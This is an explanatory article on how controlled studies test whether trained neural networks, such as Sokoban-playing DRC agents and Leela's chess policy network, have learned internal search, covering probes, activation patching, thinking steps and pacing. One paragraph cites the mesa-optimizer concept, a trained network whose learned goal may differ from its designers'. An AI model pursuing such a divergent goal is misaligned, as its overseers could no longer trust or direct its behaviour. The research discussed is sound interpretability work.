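# How Controlled Studies Test Whether a Neural Network Has Learned to Search

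## What counts as search, and the networks used to test for it

In artificial intelligence, search means choosing an action by generating several possible plans, predicting how each would turn out and taking the best. A plan is a sequence of future actions, and it can stop short of the goal. Chess programs have searched this way for decades, using procedures that programmers wrote by hand. The main alternative is a heuristic, a rule such as "capture an undefended piece" that picks an action from features of the current state without comparing possible futures.

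This distinction is harder to draw for neural networks, because nobody writes their procedures. Training adjusts a network's numerical weights until its outputs score well, without specifying how the network should produce them. Some networks play puzzle games and chess very well with no search program attached. They may have learned to search, or they may have learned a large stock of heuristics that yields mostly the same moves.

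A tiny Sokoban level illustrates the difficulty. In this game, a player walks around a walled grid and must get every box onto a target. The player pushes a box by walking into it, but cannot push more than one box at a time or pull any. In the map below, `#` is a wall, `@` the player, `$` a box and `.` a target.

```
######
# @###
# $###
# .$.#
######
```

The player stands directly above the nearer box. Pushing that box down once puts it on a target but makes the level unsolvable, because the box then fills the only entrance to the other box's corridor. It has a wall beneath it and a box to its right, so no push can move it again, and the player has no way to get behind the other box. To solve the level, the player walks left, down twice and right, pushes the farther box right onto its target, returns by the same route, and only then pushes the nearer box down. This takes eleven moves.

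A player who follows the heuristic "push the nearest box onto the nearest free target" loses on the first move. A player who searches compares the two openings, predicts that one of them leaves a box stuck, and takes the other. But a player with one more rule, "never fill a target that is the only way through to another box", also starts with the far box. That rule captures what looking ahead would show, but applying it requires only the current layout. Solving the level therefore rules out the simple heuristic but doesn't distinguish search from the better one.

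### Three definitions

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) at DeepMind trained agents by model-free reinforcement learning. The agents learned from rewards alone, with no built-in model of the game to simulate what would happen next. Many definitions of planning would exclude such agents because they require explicit deliberation with a model. In response, Guez and colleagues asked whether a deep network trained on examples until it copied a planning process almost perfectly should be disqualified because of its inner workings. They preferred a "behaviourist approach" and named three properties that a planning agent should have.

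A planner can generalise by computing an answer for a situation it has never met, while a network that only stores answers will struggle with the huge number of possible layouts. A planner should also learn from less data, on the argument that the rules of a game are easier to learn than the value of every position in it. Finally, it should make good use of extra thinking time, which should matter most where the agent cannot undo a mistake.

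The worry about the extra Sokoban rule doesn't arise under this definition, because a network with a good enough stock of rules counts as planning if its behaviour has the three properties. The properties come in degrees, and Guez and colleagues set no threshold for them. They claim only that their agent has many of the characteristics of a planner. The definition can also miss a network that does search, because a network that performs a fixed amount of computation for each position cannot benefit from extra time.

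Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, argued that behaviour of this kind might come from mechanisms other than planning, and defined planning by what happens inside the network. Under their definition, an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. The agent can predict consequences in any way, so it doesn't need an explicit model of the world. They note that this definition is close to older ones. Classical AI treated planning as the search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, and neuroscientists have defined it as selecting actions by the desirability of their outcomes.

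In the tiny level, an agent meets these conditions if its internal state contains a candidate plan such as "push the near box down", if it drops that plan because the plan would strand the other box, and if its first move depends on the replacement plan. Evaluation is the hardest of the three to establish. When a bad plan turns into a good one inside a network, the network may have evaluated and rejected the bad plan, or later computation may have overwritten an early guess without evaluating it.

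Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, objected that Guez and colleagues had claimed internal planning without making precise what that meant, and they split the notion up. A plan is a sequence of future actions. A plan is *causally represented* if a simple model can read it from the network and if editing the network changes it accordingly. Write $z_t$ for the network's internal state at time $t$, $s_k$ for a hypothetical state of the game at a later time $k$, and $m$ for a simple model such as logistic regression. The first requirement is that

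$$a_k \approx m(z_t, s_k)$$

on average, where $a_k$ is the action the agent takes at time $k$. The second is that the relation survives when researchers modify $z_t$: if the edited state now reads "push left", the agent goes on to push left. Search, for Taufeeque and colleagues, is a decision process that generates multiple partial or complete plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the one with the highest value. The evaluation may be rough, and may itself rest on heuristics. What search cannot do without is competing plans and a choice between them.

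The verdict of Guez and colleagues depends on behaviour alone, so it would be the same for any two networks that play alike. The other two definitions separate cases that look identical on the board:

| What happens inside the network | Bush and colleagues | Taufeeque and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rules map the current layout to a move; no future moves stored | Not planning | No plan, no search |
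| Rules lay out a single route, which the agent follows | Not planning, for want of evaluation | Causally represented plan, no search |
| The network lays out one route, finds a flaw and repairs it | Planning | Causally represented plan; search only if the old and new routes compete |
| The network holds several routes and takes the best | Planning | Search |

The disagreement matters for the repaired route. Both groups examined Sokoban agents of the same design. Bush and colleagues saw a strong resemblance to a known search algorithm, while Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that their agent performs no explicit search.

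Part of the interest in the question comes from AI safety. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues described the mesa-optimizer, a trained network that is itself an optimizer, and warned that its goal may differ from the one its designers trained it for. A network that searches ranks plans by some criterion, so it may be a mesa-optimizer. In a later set of conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call their Sokoban network a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer".

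### The Sokoban agent

The standard research version of Sokoban has four boxes, four targets and an open area of 8 × 8 squares, usually surrounded by a wall that makes the board 10 × 10. Deciding whether a Sokoban level has a solution is PSPACE-complete in general, and no efficient method is known. The agent receives +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, +10 for completing the level, and a small penalty for every step. An episode ends after about 120 steps if the agent has not finished.

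The step penalty is 0.01 for Guez and colleagues and for Bush and colleagues, but 0.1 for Taufeeque and colleagues. With a penalty of 0.1, the eleven-move solution of the tiny level earns 10.9 points in total, while an agent that grabs the near box first gets stuck and ends on −11 after 120 steps. With a penalty of 0.01, the totals are 11.89 and −0.2. This difference matters for any test that looks at wasted moves, because each one loses ten times as much reward in one setting as in the other. The available actions also differ. The agent of Bush and colleagues can choose to stay still, which is a NOOP, an action that leaves the environment unchanged, while the main agent of Taufeeque and colleagues can only move up, down, left or right.

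DeepMind released Boxoban, a large collection of levels for this game, in three grades. The *unfiltered* levels come straight from a random generator, while the *medium* and *hard* levels are ones that trained agents had failed to solve. Taufeeque and colleagues trained on 900,000 unfiltered levels and tested on 1,000 other unfiltered levels, 50,000 medium levels and about 3,400 hard ones. Bush and colleagues also trained on the unfiltered set, as Guez and colleagues did for most of their experiments.

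The agent in all three studies is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, which Guez and colleagues introduced. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network, one that carries a memory forward from each time step to the next. A ConvLSTM arranges that memory as a grid and updates each cell of the grid from the cells around it. A DRC(*D*,*N*) stacks *D* ConvLSTM layers and runs the whole stack *N* times before each action. Each run is a tick. Write $x$ for the encoded picture of the board, $u_0$ for the memory left over from the previous step and $F$ for one pass through the stack. The memory after tick $n$ is then

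$$u_n = F(u_{n-1}, x), \qquad n = 1, \dots, N$$

and the agent chooses its action from $u_N$, which it also carries into the next step. Every tick uses the same weights, though the layers differ from one another. The most common version, DRC(3,3), makes three ticks per action, which amounts to nine layers of computation in sequence. Two output heads then read the result: one gives the probability of each action and the other estimates how much reward is still to come.

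The designers added some general-purpose shortcuts. The output of the top layer feeds back into the bottom one at the next tick. Each layer also receives averages and maxima taken over the whole grid, because layers that look only at neighbouring cells would otherwise pass information across the board slowly. Nothing in the design resembles a search tree or a simulator of the game, so if the trained agent searches, it learned to do so during training.

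The DRC suits this research because its memory grid has the same layout as the board, so researchers can examine what the network stores at a particular square. Its memory also persists between steps, so showing the agent the same board again gives it *N* more ticks on the same problem. A time step in which the observation repeats and the agent's action has no effect is called a thinking step. The usual comparison network, a ResNet, has no memory between steps, so extra steps don't help it.

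"DRC(3,3)", however, refers to a design rather than a single trained network. Taufeeque and colleagues trained theirs for about 2 billion steps, while Bush and colleagues trained theirs for 250 million, and the two groups gave their networks the board in different formats. A finding about one trained copy may not hold for another.

### The chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a Monte Carlo tree search, which uses the network's suggestions to decide which continuations to explore. Because the full engine is built to search, it can't be used to test whether a network has learned to search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) therefore discarded the tree search and kept only the policy network, which takes a position and returns a probability for each legal move in one forward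 pass. Any look-ahead must happen within that pass. The policy network alone still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

The network is a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, about eighty times as many as a DRC(3,3). Leela has one position for each of the 64 squares of the board, whereas a language model has one for each word or word fragment. Each layer has 24 attention heads, which copy information from square to square. The score of a move depends only on the final activations at the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. Leela's input normally includes earlier boards from the game as well as the current one. Jenner and colleagues fine-tuned a version that takes only the current board, and later work, including *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025),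 uses the same version because it makes altered boards simpler to construct.

Leela plays games against itself, choosing each move by tree search, and its policy network then learns to reproduce the share of visits that the search gave to each move (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*). The network therefore resembles the hypothetical network of Guez and colleagues that learns to copy a planner. Because this training rewards any shortcut that produces the search's answer, strong play alone is weak evidence that the network looks ahead.

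Jenner and colleagues claim only that the network uses *look-ahead*, meaning that it represents future moves and those representations affect its choice. They do not claim that it compares several lines of play or that it looks ahead in every position. In the vocabulary of Taufeeque and colleagues, look-ahead is closer to a causally represented plan than to search. Jenner and colleagues use puzzles with a single winning move and a recorded principal variation, which is the best line of play for both sides, so that they have a correct plan to look for.

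Leela has no memory between passes, so it gives the same answer each time it is shown the same position. Tests based on thinking steps or stalling therefore do not apply to it, and the evidence has to come from the positions it solves and from what researchers find inside the network.

### Looking inside: probes, patching and ablation

A probe is a simple model, usually a linear one, that researchers train to read a specific piece of information from a network's activations (the numbers that the network computes as it runs). Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for every square of the Sokoban board, whether the agent will later push a box off that square, and in which direction. On the tiny level, a probe applied to an agent with the right plan should return "down" at the near box and "right" at the far one before the agent has moved. The probe needs to be simple because a powerful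 one could compute the answer itself. As a check, Bush and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the raw board and compared the scores. A good score shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. Researchers therefore follow up with a causal intervention, in which they edit the activations to change the probe's reading and see whether the behaviour changes to match.

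Activation patching uses two runs of the same network. The "clean" run uses the original position, and the "corrupted" run uses a slightly altered one, such as a position with a piece added or removed. The researcher then repeats the clean run but replaces the activations at one place, such as a single square in a single layer, with those from the corrupted run, and lets the computation continue. If the output changes a lot, that place held information the network needed. Jenner and colleagues measure the change as a fall in the log odds of the correct move. A fall of 1 lowers a probability of 50% to about 27%. The choice of corruption determines what the method can detect, and a drastic change to the board alters too many activations at once to show which information mattered.

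Ablation removes part of a network, or sets it to zero, and measures how much worse the network performs. The part can be as small as one attention entry out of about 1.5 million, which Jenner and colleagues zeroed, or as large as the whole network's recurrence. Removing a component before training shows what the design needs to master the task, and the network is free to find another method that doesn't use the missing part. Guez and colleagues did this when they compared versions of the DRC with and without repeated ticks. Removing a component from a trained network, called a lesion, shows what that network relies on. However, the remaining layers may then receive values unlike any they met in training and fail for reasons unrelated to the missing component's function.

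### What a result is worth

Researchers treat certain observable results as signatures of search: improvement with extra computation, say, or a probe that reads moves far in advance. A signature is evidence for search only to the extent that it is more likely in a searching network than in a heuristic one. In the form of Bayes' rule for odds,

$$\frac{P(\text{search} \mid \text{signature})}{P(\text{heuristics} \mid \text{signature})} = \frac{P(\text{search})}{P(\text{heuristics})} \times \frac{P(\text{signature} \mid \text{search})}{P(\text{signature} \mid \text{heuristics})}$$

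and the last fraction, the likelihood ratio, measures what the test contributes. If it equals 1, the test has taught nothing, however impressive the result looks.

In the tiny Sokoban level, the strength of the evidence depends heavily on the denominator of that fraction, which is how often a network that doesn't search solves the level. Suppose, with invented figures, that a searching network solves it 95 times in 100. Networks that always push the nearest box almost never solve it, so a success is overwhelming evidence for search over that heuristic. Networks that also follow the rule about blocked entrances might solve it 90 times in 100. The ratio is then 95/90, or about 1.06, and a success barely changes the odds. A test that rules out simple heuristics may therefore provide little or no evidence against elaborate ones.

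Jenner and colleagues used a version of this reasoning in their patching experiments. They wanted altered positions that would affect look-ahead but mostly not shallow heuristics. To find them, they made many small random changes to each position and kept those that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but barely affected the output of a smaller, weaker version of Leela. Using the weaker network as a stand-in for heuristics is sensible but open to question, because the larger network might owe its advantage to better heuristics, and the smaller one might look ahead a little itself. Researchers can estimate both likelihoods more reliably by running the same test on known-answer networks, which are built or trained so that researchers already know whether the networks search.

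The numerator can also fall well short of 1. Sandmann and colleagues report that Leela's intermediate layers often contain the right solution to a puzzle, but the final output overrides it. A test that scored only the move played would count these puzzles as failures, and it would be wrong to conclude from them that the network had not looked ahead.

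## Does the network do better with extra computation?

A search program with more time can examine more plans, so it should play better from the same position, while a heuristic that finishes in one pass gains nothing from the extra time. Guez and colleagues tested for this difference by giving trained Sokoban agents additional computation before their first move, and two other groups have since repeated the test. All three found a modest gain, though mechanisms other than search could also produce it.

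### The forced-NOOP experiment

The researcher freezes a trained agent's weights so it can't learn during the test. At the start of a level, the network receives an image of the board, runs its usual *N* ticks and outputs an action. The researcher replaces that action with a NOOP, which leaves the board unchanged, and the network processes the same image for another *N* ticks, carrying its memory forward. After *k* of these thinking steps, the agent plays normally, and the researcher records whether it solves the level.

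In the notation of the previous section, an agent given $k$ thinking steps chooses its first real move from $u_{N(k+1)}$ instead of $u_N$. With six thinking steps, a DRC(3,3) runs 21 ticks before its first move instead of three. The weights, board and rules are the same in both conditions.

Guez and colleagues ran five trained networks on the same 5,000 medium levels, with up to ten forced NOOPs. The DRC networks solved about 5% more levels. A fully connected LSTM, whose memory is a flat list of numbers instead of a grid, did not improve. Guez and colleagues concluded that the DRC had learned a strategy that it refines by repeating the same step.

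The comparison with the LSTM is weakened by the LSTM's much poorer play. Even a larger version solved only 74% of unfiltered levels after a billion training steps, against 99% for the DRC(3,3). An agent that lacks basic skill may fail for reasons that extra computation would not fix.

Taufeeque and colleagues' network solved 76.6% of medium levels without thinking steps. Six thinking steps raised its success rate by 4.7%, but performance declined slightly beyond 16. If the 4.7% is a difference in percentage points, the thinking steps reduced the number of failures by about a fifth. For comparison, the second billion steps of training raised the success rate on the same levels by 6.2 points. Bush and colleagues gave their agent up to five thinking steps on 1,000 medium and 1,000 hard levels, and it solved more of both.

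The gain varies a good deal with the design of the network:

| Network | Thinking steps | Change on medium levels |
|---|---|---|
| DRC networks (Guez and colleagues) | up to 10 | about 5% more solved |
| Fully connected LSTM (Guez and colleagues) | up to 10 | no improvement |
| DRC(3,3) (Taufeeque and colleagues) | 6 | 4.7% more solved |
| DRC(1,9) (Bush and colleagues) | 5 | 0.8% more solved |

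Five thinking steps give the DRC(1,9) 45 extra ticks, three times as many as they give a DRC(3,3), but it solved only eight more levels in a thousand. A net change that small could arise by chance if a few dozen levels switched outcome in one direction or the other. Bush and colleagues count the gain as behavioural evidence of planning, but the evidence is weak. The agent had also trained for only 100 million steps and solved 84.9% of unseen levels, so it may have had less skill to apply during the extra ticks. In tests by Taufeeque and colleagues, the smallest design, DRC(1,1), benefited from extra computation much as their DRC(3,3) did. The size of the gain doesn't depend on the number of ticks alone.

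The thinking-step test cannot be run on a ResNet, which has no memory, but a ResNet may still form a plan. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to predict future box pushes from their ResNet's activations. It scored 84.5%, close to the 86.4% of the equivalent probe on the DRC(3,3), although they tested the two probes on different sets of levels. Probes on single layers of the ResNet showed the plan improving through the early and middle layers. The ResNet seems to do from layer to layer some of what the DRC does from tick to tick, but only the DRC can be given extra computation after training. The thinking-step test can therefore detect one kind of searching network but will miss others.

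### What changes during the extra steps

Probes can show how an agent's plan changes while the agent waits. Bush and colleagues held their agent still for five steps (15 ticks) in 1,000 episodes and decoded its planned movements and box pushes after each tick. They scored each decoded plan against what the agent went on to do, using F1, which falls when the plan contains wrong moves or omits moves the agent later makes. The score rose over the 15 ticks in all three layers of the network. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same rise in their own agent. They also found that the chains of planned pushes leading away from the boxes grew longer with additional computation, including across the three ticks within a single time step.

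These scores measure whether the plan matches the agent's own later behaviour, not whether the plan is good. An agent that settled early on a disastrous push and then carried it out would score well. The probes may also exaggerate the rise. Taufeeque and colleagues left the first five steps of every episode out of their probe's training data, reasoning that the plan is still forming then, so the probe was not trained on activations from the earliest ticks. Bush and colleagues trained theirs only on activations from the last tick of each step, so its training data did not cover the ticks in between. The two probes show the same trend despite these different gaps in their training data, which is reassuring, but only the higher success rate shows that the longer plans are better.

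With extra thinking steps, the agent's behaviour changes in a way consistent with a longer plan. Taufeeque and colleagues looked at levels that their agent solved with six thinking steps but not with none. Without thinking steps, the agent put its first box on a target about four steps too early on these levels, and much earlier than on an average level. With six thinking steps, it avoided this mistake. The smaller DRC(1,1) showed the full pattern. With extra thinking steps, it placed its first three boxes later but its fourth sooner, so it finished the level faster.

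Because they chose these levels by their outcome, the comparison was bound to show thinking time correcting something. The overall gain confirms that thinking time corrects more mistakes than it introduces, but it does introduce some. Taufeeque and colleagues describe a medium level where the agent without thinking time blocks one box's route while pushing another. With six thinking steps, it changes the order and solves the level. In another level, thinking time removes a long stretch of aimless walking. In a third, the agent solves the level either way, but after thinking it starts with a different box, has to backtrack and takes longer.

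Taufeeque and colleagues grouped levels by the number of thinking steps at which the DRC(3,3) first solved them. The groups that took more steps had longer optimal solutions. The DRC(1,1) showed no such trend, which the researchers took as a sign that its ability to plan is limited.

Bush and colleagues tested the dependence on length more directly, using levels in which, as in the tiny level, pushing the near box onto its target seals the corridor that leads to the far one. They varied only the corridor's length in each level. For each length, they counted how many thinking steps the agent needed to solve at least half of the levels. It needed none when the corridor was 2 squares long, one at the next length, two at 10 squares and three at 14. The next length is 6 squares in their description of the levels but 4 in their results.

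In the longest corridors, the plan decoded after the third tick, when the agent would normally move, was to step straight into the near box and push it onto the target. Over the following thinking steps, the planned path grew backwards from the far box, square by square, until it reached the corridor entrance. The plan then changed, and the agent pushed the near box out of the way. In a related set of 200 levels with the same trap, the agent solved none without thinking time and the vast majority with it.

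### When the effect appears in training

Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their agent every million steps during the first 50 million steps of training, a fifth of the total. For each copy, they counted how many more of 1,000 medium levels it solved when given five thinking steps, and measured how well probes could read its plans. The two measures were strongly correlated, and copies with poorly formed plans gained little from thinking time. The gain was also larger in copies whose decoded plans improved more between the first and fifteenth tick.

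We would expect this if thinking time works by improving the plan. But almost everything about a network improves during early training, and any two skills that grow over the same period will correlate. The 50 copies also come from a single training run, so they are not 50 independent pieces of evidence. The second correlation is slightly stronger evidence than the first because it links the gain in levels to the change in the plan while the agent waits, but a network that was merely becoming more competent might still show both.

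Taufeeque and colleagues compared success with eight thinking steps and with none over a much longer training run. Most of the benefit from thinking had appeared by 70 million steps, less than 4% of the way through training. It grew a little more until about 200 million, then held steady on hard levels and slowly shrank on medium ones. The network also kept improving without thinking time, solving 47.9% of medium levels at 100 million steps and 76.6% at the end. The researchers speculate that it developed better heuristics for when to think, which made it less short-sighted by default.

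Another possible explanation is that the network learned to do more in its three standard ticks, leaving fewer medium levels that it could solve only with extra ticks. Under either explanation, the benefit of extra thinking time is a poor measure of overall skill. It appeared early, while the network still failed about half of the medium levels, and most of the later improvement came without any increase in the benefit.

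### Explanations other than search

**Settling from the starting value.** A recurrent network begins each level with a memory that has nothing to do with the board, and the first few ticks may simply move it to where the rest of the network works well. A one-number network shows how this could look like thinking. Suppose its memory follows

$$u_n = \tfrac{1}{2}\,u_{n-1} + x, \qquad u_0 = 0,$$

and the right answer is $2x$. After three ticks it holds $1.75x$, an error of 12.5%. After 21 ticks, the number that a DRC(3,3) has after six thinking steps, the error is less than one part in a million. This network has improved steadily with extra computation, and it has considered no alternatives at all.

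If extra computation helped only by letting the memory settle, the time required should depend on the network and very little on the level. In the corridor experiment, however, the time the agent needs grows with the distance to squares it will not reach for many moves, even though it always starts beside the same box and the same target. Levels that take more thinking steps also have longer solutions, which is further evidence that settling is not the only explanation. Taufeeque and colleagues also note that their agent takes more than six steps on average to place its first box even without forced thinking, so on a typical level the memory has had at least 18 ticks to settle by then. Settling may still account for some of the benefit in levels where the agent can ruin its chances within a move or two.

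In **local constraint propagation**, each square repeatedly updates a label according to its neighbours' labels. In the tiny level, the far box has to move right, so the player must at some point stand on the square to its left, and that square is labelled "needed". The near box would go onto the same square, so the rule "do not push a box onto a needed square while the far box is unsolved" gives the correct first move. With a longer corridor, the label has to travel back along it one square at a time, by the rule "if the player needs this square, the player needs the one before it". A network that works like this takes more ticks when the corridor is longer, builds its path backwards from the far end, and changes its first move when the label reaches the entrance. Bush and colleagues report all three behaviours.

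The corridor levels needed roughly one more thinking step for every four squares, which is also well within the limit on how fast the network can pass information. Information in the DRC(3,3) can pass between neighbouring squares once per layer, which allows nine squares per time step, not counting the shortcuts that pool the whole grid.

A network of this kind repairs a single route, so Bush and colleagues could reasonably classify it as planning, but Taufeeque and colleagues would not call it search. The thinking-step experiments can't distinguish a parallel search from a spreading label, because both get further with more ticks and take longer when the relevant squares are further away.

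Taufeeque and colleagues' agents could not choose to stand still, so in training they would have seen an unchanged board only after a blocked move. A run of identical pictures might put the agent's memory into an unfamiliar state and change its behaviour for reasons unrelated to planning. For instance, the agent might become generally slower to push boxes, which would help in a game where players usually lose by pushing too hastily.

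Bush and colleagues' agent had a stay-still action and also benefited, so the effect doesn't depend on the repeated picture being entirely unfamiliar. A general tendency to avoid pushing would not explain why the decoded plans get longer, or why the required time increases with the length of a corridor. A direct control would give the network the same number of ticks on an unrelated board before showing it the real one. Some of the benefit should remain if it came from passing time or unfamiliar memory states, but none should remain if it came from work on the particular level.

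### The comparison with A\* search

If the agent searches, levels that demand more search should require more thinking steps. Taufeeque and colleagues checked this against A\*, a standard search algorithm. A\* keeps a list of positions it has reached but not yet explored. It repeatedly takes the position with the lowest value of

$$f = g + h,$$

where $g$ is the number of moves made so far and $h$ is an estimate of the moves still to come, and adds the positions that are one move further on. Each position it processes in this way is an expanded node, and the number of expanded nodes says how much searching the level cost. For $h$, Taufeeque and colleagues added up the distance from each box to its nearest target, counted in horizontal and vertical steps. With this estimate, A\* took between a few seconds and 15 minutes per level.

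They report that the number of thinking steps the DRC needed did not correlate with the number of nodes A\* expanded, though they mention a weak correlation towards the end in the caption to their plot. They also found no internal estimate of the value of individual plans. From these two results they conclude, with low confidence, that the DRC does not perform explicit search.

The inference is fragile because node counts depend heavily on the estimate $h$. In the tiny level, both boxes start one square from a target, so $h = 2$. Pushing the near box down loses the game, but it reduces $h$ to 1 and gives $f = 1 + 1 = 2$. The correct first move, to the left, leaves $h$ at 2 and gives $f = 3$. A\* therefore explores the losing move first, and it expands all five positions the player can reach after that move before it finds the eleven-move solution. An agent that had learned to recognise sealed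 corridors would explore none of them. It could search as systematically as A\* over a much smaller set of positions, and its effort would still bear little relation to the node count. Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge that the DRC may search with a different heuristic.

Node counts also measure the work of a serial search. A\* expands one position at a time, while a DRC updates every square of its grid at each tick, and Bush and colleagues observed it extending several planned routes at once. If each position allows $b$ moves and the solution is $d$ moves deep, a serial search without a good heuristic may have to expand on the order of $b^d$ nodes. A search that extended all its branches together would need only about $d$ rounds. Such an agent should need more thinking steps for longer solutions but not for higher node counts, which is what Taufeeque and colleagues found. However, constraint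 propagation should also produce this pattern. The comparison is decent evidence that the network does not imitate A\*, but weak evidence about whether it searches in some other way.

### Overthinking and path independence

The small decline beyond 16 thinking steps is an example of overthinking, in which a recurrent network reaches a good answer and then loses it as it continues to run. In 2022, Arpit Bansal and colleagues explicitly aimed to avoid this in their work on recurrent networks that learn algorithms. Another one-number network, whose memory follows $u_n = u_{n-1} + x$, illustrates the cause. Training at three ticks fits the output layer to a memory of $3x$. After 21 ticks the memory holds $21x$, so the output is wrong even though the problem hasn't changed.

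The earlier network, with $u_n = \tfrac{1}{2}u_{n-1} + x$, can't fail like this. It has a fixed point, a value $u^*$ that satisfies $u^* = F(u^*, x)$, and each tick halves the distance to it. It also arrives at $2x$ from any starting value, whether that is 0 or 1,000. Researchers who study equilibrium models, networks that run until their state stops changing, call this property path independence: the final state depends on the problem and not on where the computation began. Formally,

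$$\lim_{n \to \infty} u_n \text{ is the same for every } u_0, \text{ given } x.$$

Whether extra ticks help depends more on path independence than on whether the network searches. A path-independent network keeps arriving at the same answer however long it runs, even if that answer is wrong. Extra ticks will help if the answer is right and the standard number of ticks was too few to reach it. In a network that isn't path-independent, the process that produced a good plan may later overwrite it.

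The DRC's design gives it some protection when it runs for extra ticks. It feeds the encoded board into every layer at every tick, so the network always has access to the problem. Its memory also persists across an episode of up to 120 steps, so training exposes a DRC(3,3) to runs of hundreds of ticks. But the board usually changes during these runs, and training doesn't reward the network for keeping its plan stable while the board stays the same.

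The record on long thinking times is correspondingly mixed. Taufeeque and colleagues tried their agent on a public collection of 23 sets of Sokoban levels, many of them larger than its training levels, with thinking steps doubling from 2 up to 128. For most sets they found some benefit from two to four steps and none from more. Individual levels went in both directions:

- The agent solved one level with 0 to 16 thinking steps and failed it with 32 or more.
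- It solved another only with 32 or more, and a third only with 128.
- Two further levels defeated it at every setting, though it found decent partial solutions.

Picking the best of several settings on the same levels can overstate the benefit of extra thinking. In one set of 52 levels, success rose from 28.8% with no thinking steps to 36.5% with two, but that is a gain of only four levels, and two steps was the best of eight settings. Results on individual levels are harder to dismiss. The agent solves one level only after 128 steps, or 384 extra ticks, which shows that its memory can keep changing in useful ways long after any plausible settling period. The changes are not always useful, since the agent also stops solving a level after 32 steps.

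Other observations bear on path independence. Bush and colleagues gave their agent boards on which it did not appear. It still formed plans that connected boxes to targets, but in some of these levels the plan disappeared after many steps and nothing replaced it, which would not happen if the network were resting at a fixed point. They also changed levels partway through. When they added a wall across a planned route, the agent found a new route in all five of the examples they show. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, it switched in three examples and kept the old plan in two. Those two plans seem to depend on the board's history as well as its present state, although the examples cover only six steps, which may have been too few for the plan to change. Bush and colleagues conjecture that the network marks some routes as complete and stops working on them.

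Taufeeque and colleagues saw behaviour closer to path independence when they edited the DRC(3,3)'s activations to force a poor plan on it. Once they stopped, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed that instead. But on a level with two equally good routes, an edit on the first step was enough to determine which one it took, so the network's plan can still depend on its earlier activations.

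The fully connected LSTM that gained nothing from forced NOOPs may have had no iterative procedure to continue, or it may have had one that went wrong when run for longer than usual. To find out which, researchers could start the network from several different memory states, show it the same board each time, and check whether its plans converge. Without that check, a negative result on the thinking-step test is even weaker evidence against search than a positive result is for it.

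## Does the agent stall when it needs more time?

In the thinking-step experiments, researchers decided how much extra computation the network received. A trained agent can also get extra computation by leaving its square and returning without moving a box. The board is then unchanged, but the network has run for several more ticks. In the tiny level, the player can step left, down, up and right, which gives a DRC(3,3) 12 more ticks before it commits to a push.

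Taufeeque and colleagues saw their agent stall and called this "pacing". They hypothesize that training rewarded pacing because it gives the network time to develop its plan. If the agent paces only when its plan is poor, something in the network must respond differently to poor plans and good ones, an ability that search also requires.

### What a circle costs

Circles cost the agent reward in two ways. Each step carries a penalty of 0.1. The same penalty appears in *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), where its stated purpose is to make agents finish levels faster. Training also discounts later rewards. Taufeeque and colleagues and Bush and colleagues both used a discount rate of 0.97, so a reward that arrives $k$ steps from now counts for only $0.97^k$ of its face value. If $V$ is the discounted value of the agent's position, waiting one step costs

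$$0.1 + (1 - 0.97)\,V.$$

In the tiny level, the eleven-move solution gives $V \approx 8.05$, so each wasted step lowers the return by about 0.34, mostly because of discounting. Bush and colleagues' agent has a step penalty of only 0.01, but it would still lose about 0.28 per wasted step.

Pacing in a four-step circle lowers the value of solving the tiny level from 8.05 to 6.74. An agent that pushes the near box first, and is stuck for the rest of a 120-step episode, gets −2.25. Even if pacing guaranteed success, it would therefore raise the expected value only when the agent's chance of solving the level without it was below about 87%. Taufeeque and colleagues' agent solves 99.3% of unseen unfiltered levels, the kind it trained on. Pacing on every such level would lose far more reward than it could gain, so training should have removed that habit. Any pacing that remains should be selective,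 unless it is an accident that training has not yet corrected.

Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, proved that in their model an optimal policy never takes "thought actions", which change the agent's internal state but not the world. If the optimal policy took $k$ of these before acting, it would earn $\gamma^k$ times what it could have earned by acting immediately, where $\gamma$ is the discount rate.

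A policy that is still improving may stall, because changing its internal state can bring out better behaviour that it already has. In one example, an agent walks along a row of ten positions towards a reward, and its initial policy walks the wrong way in one internal state and the right way in the other. After one round of improvement, the agent switches state before walking. After four rounds it does so only when far from the reward, and after ten it never does.

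The proof assumes a policy that can store the right action for every situation. A network with 1.29 million parameters can't do that for Sokoban, so thinking could stay worthwhile however long training lasts. Hanna and Corrado also assume that no reward is negative, because an agent facing only penalties could keep thinking just to postpone them. Ordinary pacing doesn't postpone the penalty, because the agent incurs it at every step.

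Taufeeque and colleagues also note that their ResNet almost never walks in circles, which suggests that training lasted long enough to remove circles that greatly reduce reward. However, a circle would trap a network without memory and make it fail the level. The same circle loses a DRC only about one point of reward, so training penalizes it much less.

### When the agent paces

On the medium levels, Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 cycles after merging any that overlapped. If they ran the whole set, the agent paced about once in every four levels. Most cycles began in the first five steps. Their slides give a median starting step of 4 and a mean of 8.3, so a minority began much later. Early pacing makes sense if it prevents irreversible mistakes, because a poor plan has the most opportunity to ruin the level at the start.

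They then used their probe for future box pushes to compare the plans at the start of cycles with plans elsewhere. Plans normally get better as an episode goes on, so they paired each step in a cycle with a non-cycle step taken at the same time in a random episode. On hard levels, the results were:

| Measure | Cycles | Matched non-cycle steps |
|---|---|---|
| F1 of the decoded plan at the start | 51.13% | 68.13% |
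| Gain in F1 per step | 0.96 points | 0.60 points |
| Growth in plan length per step | 2.03 squares | 1.37 squares |

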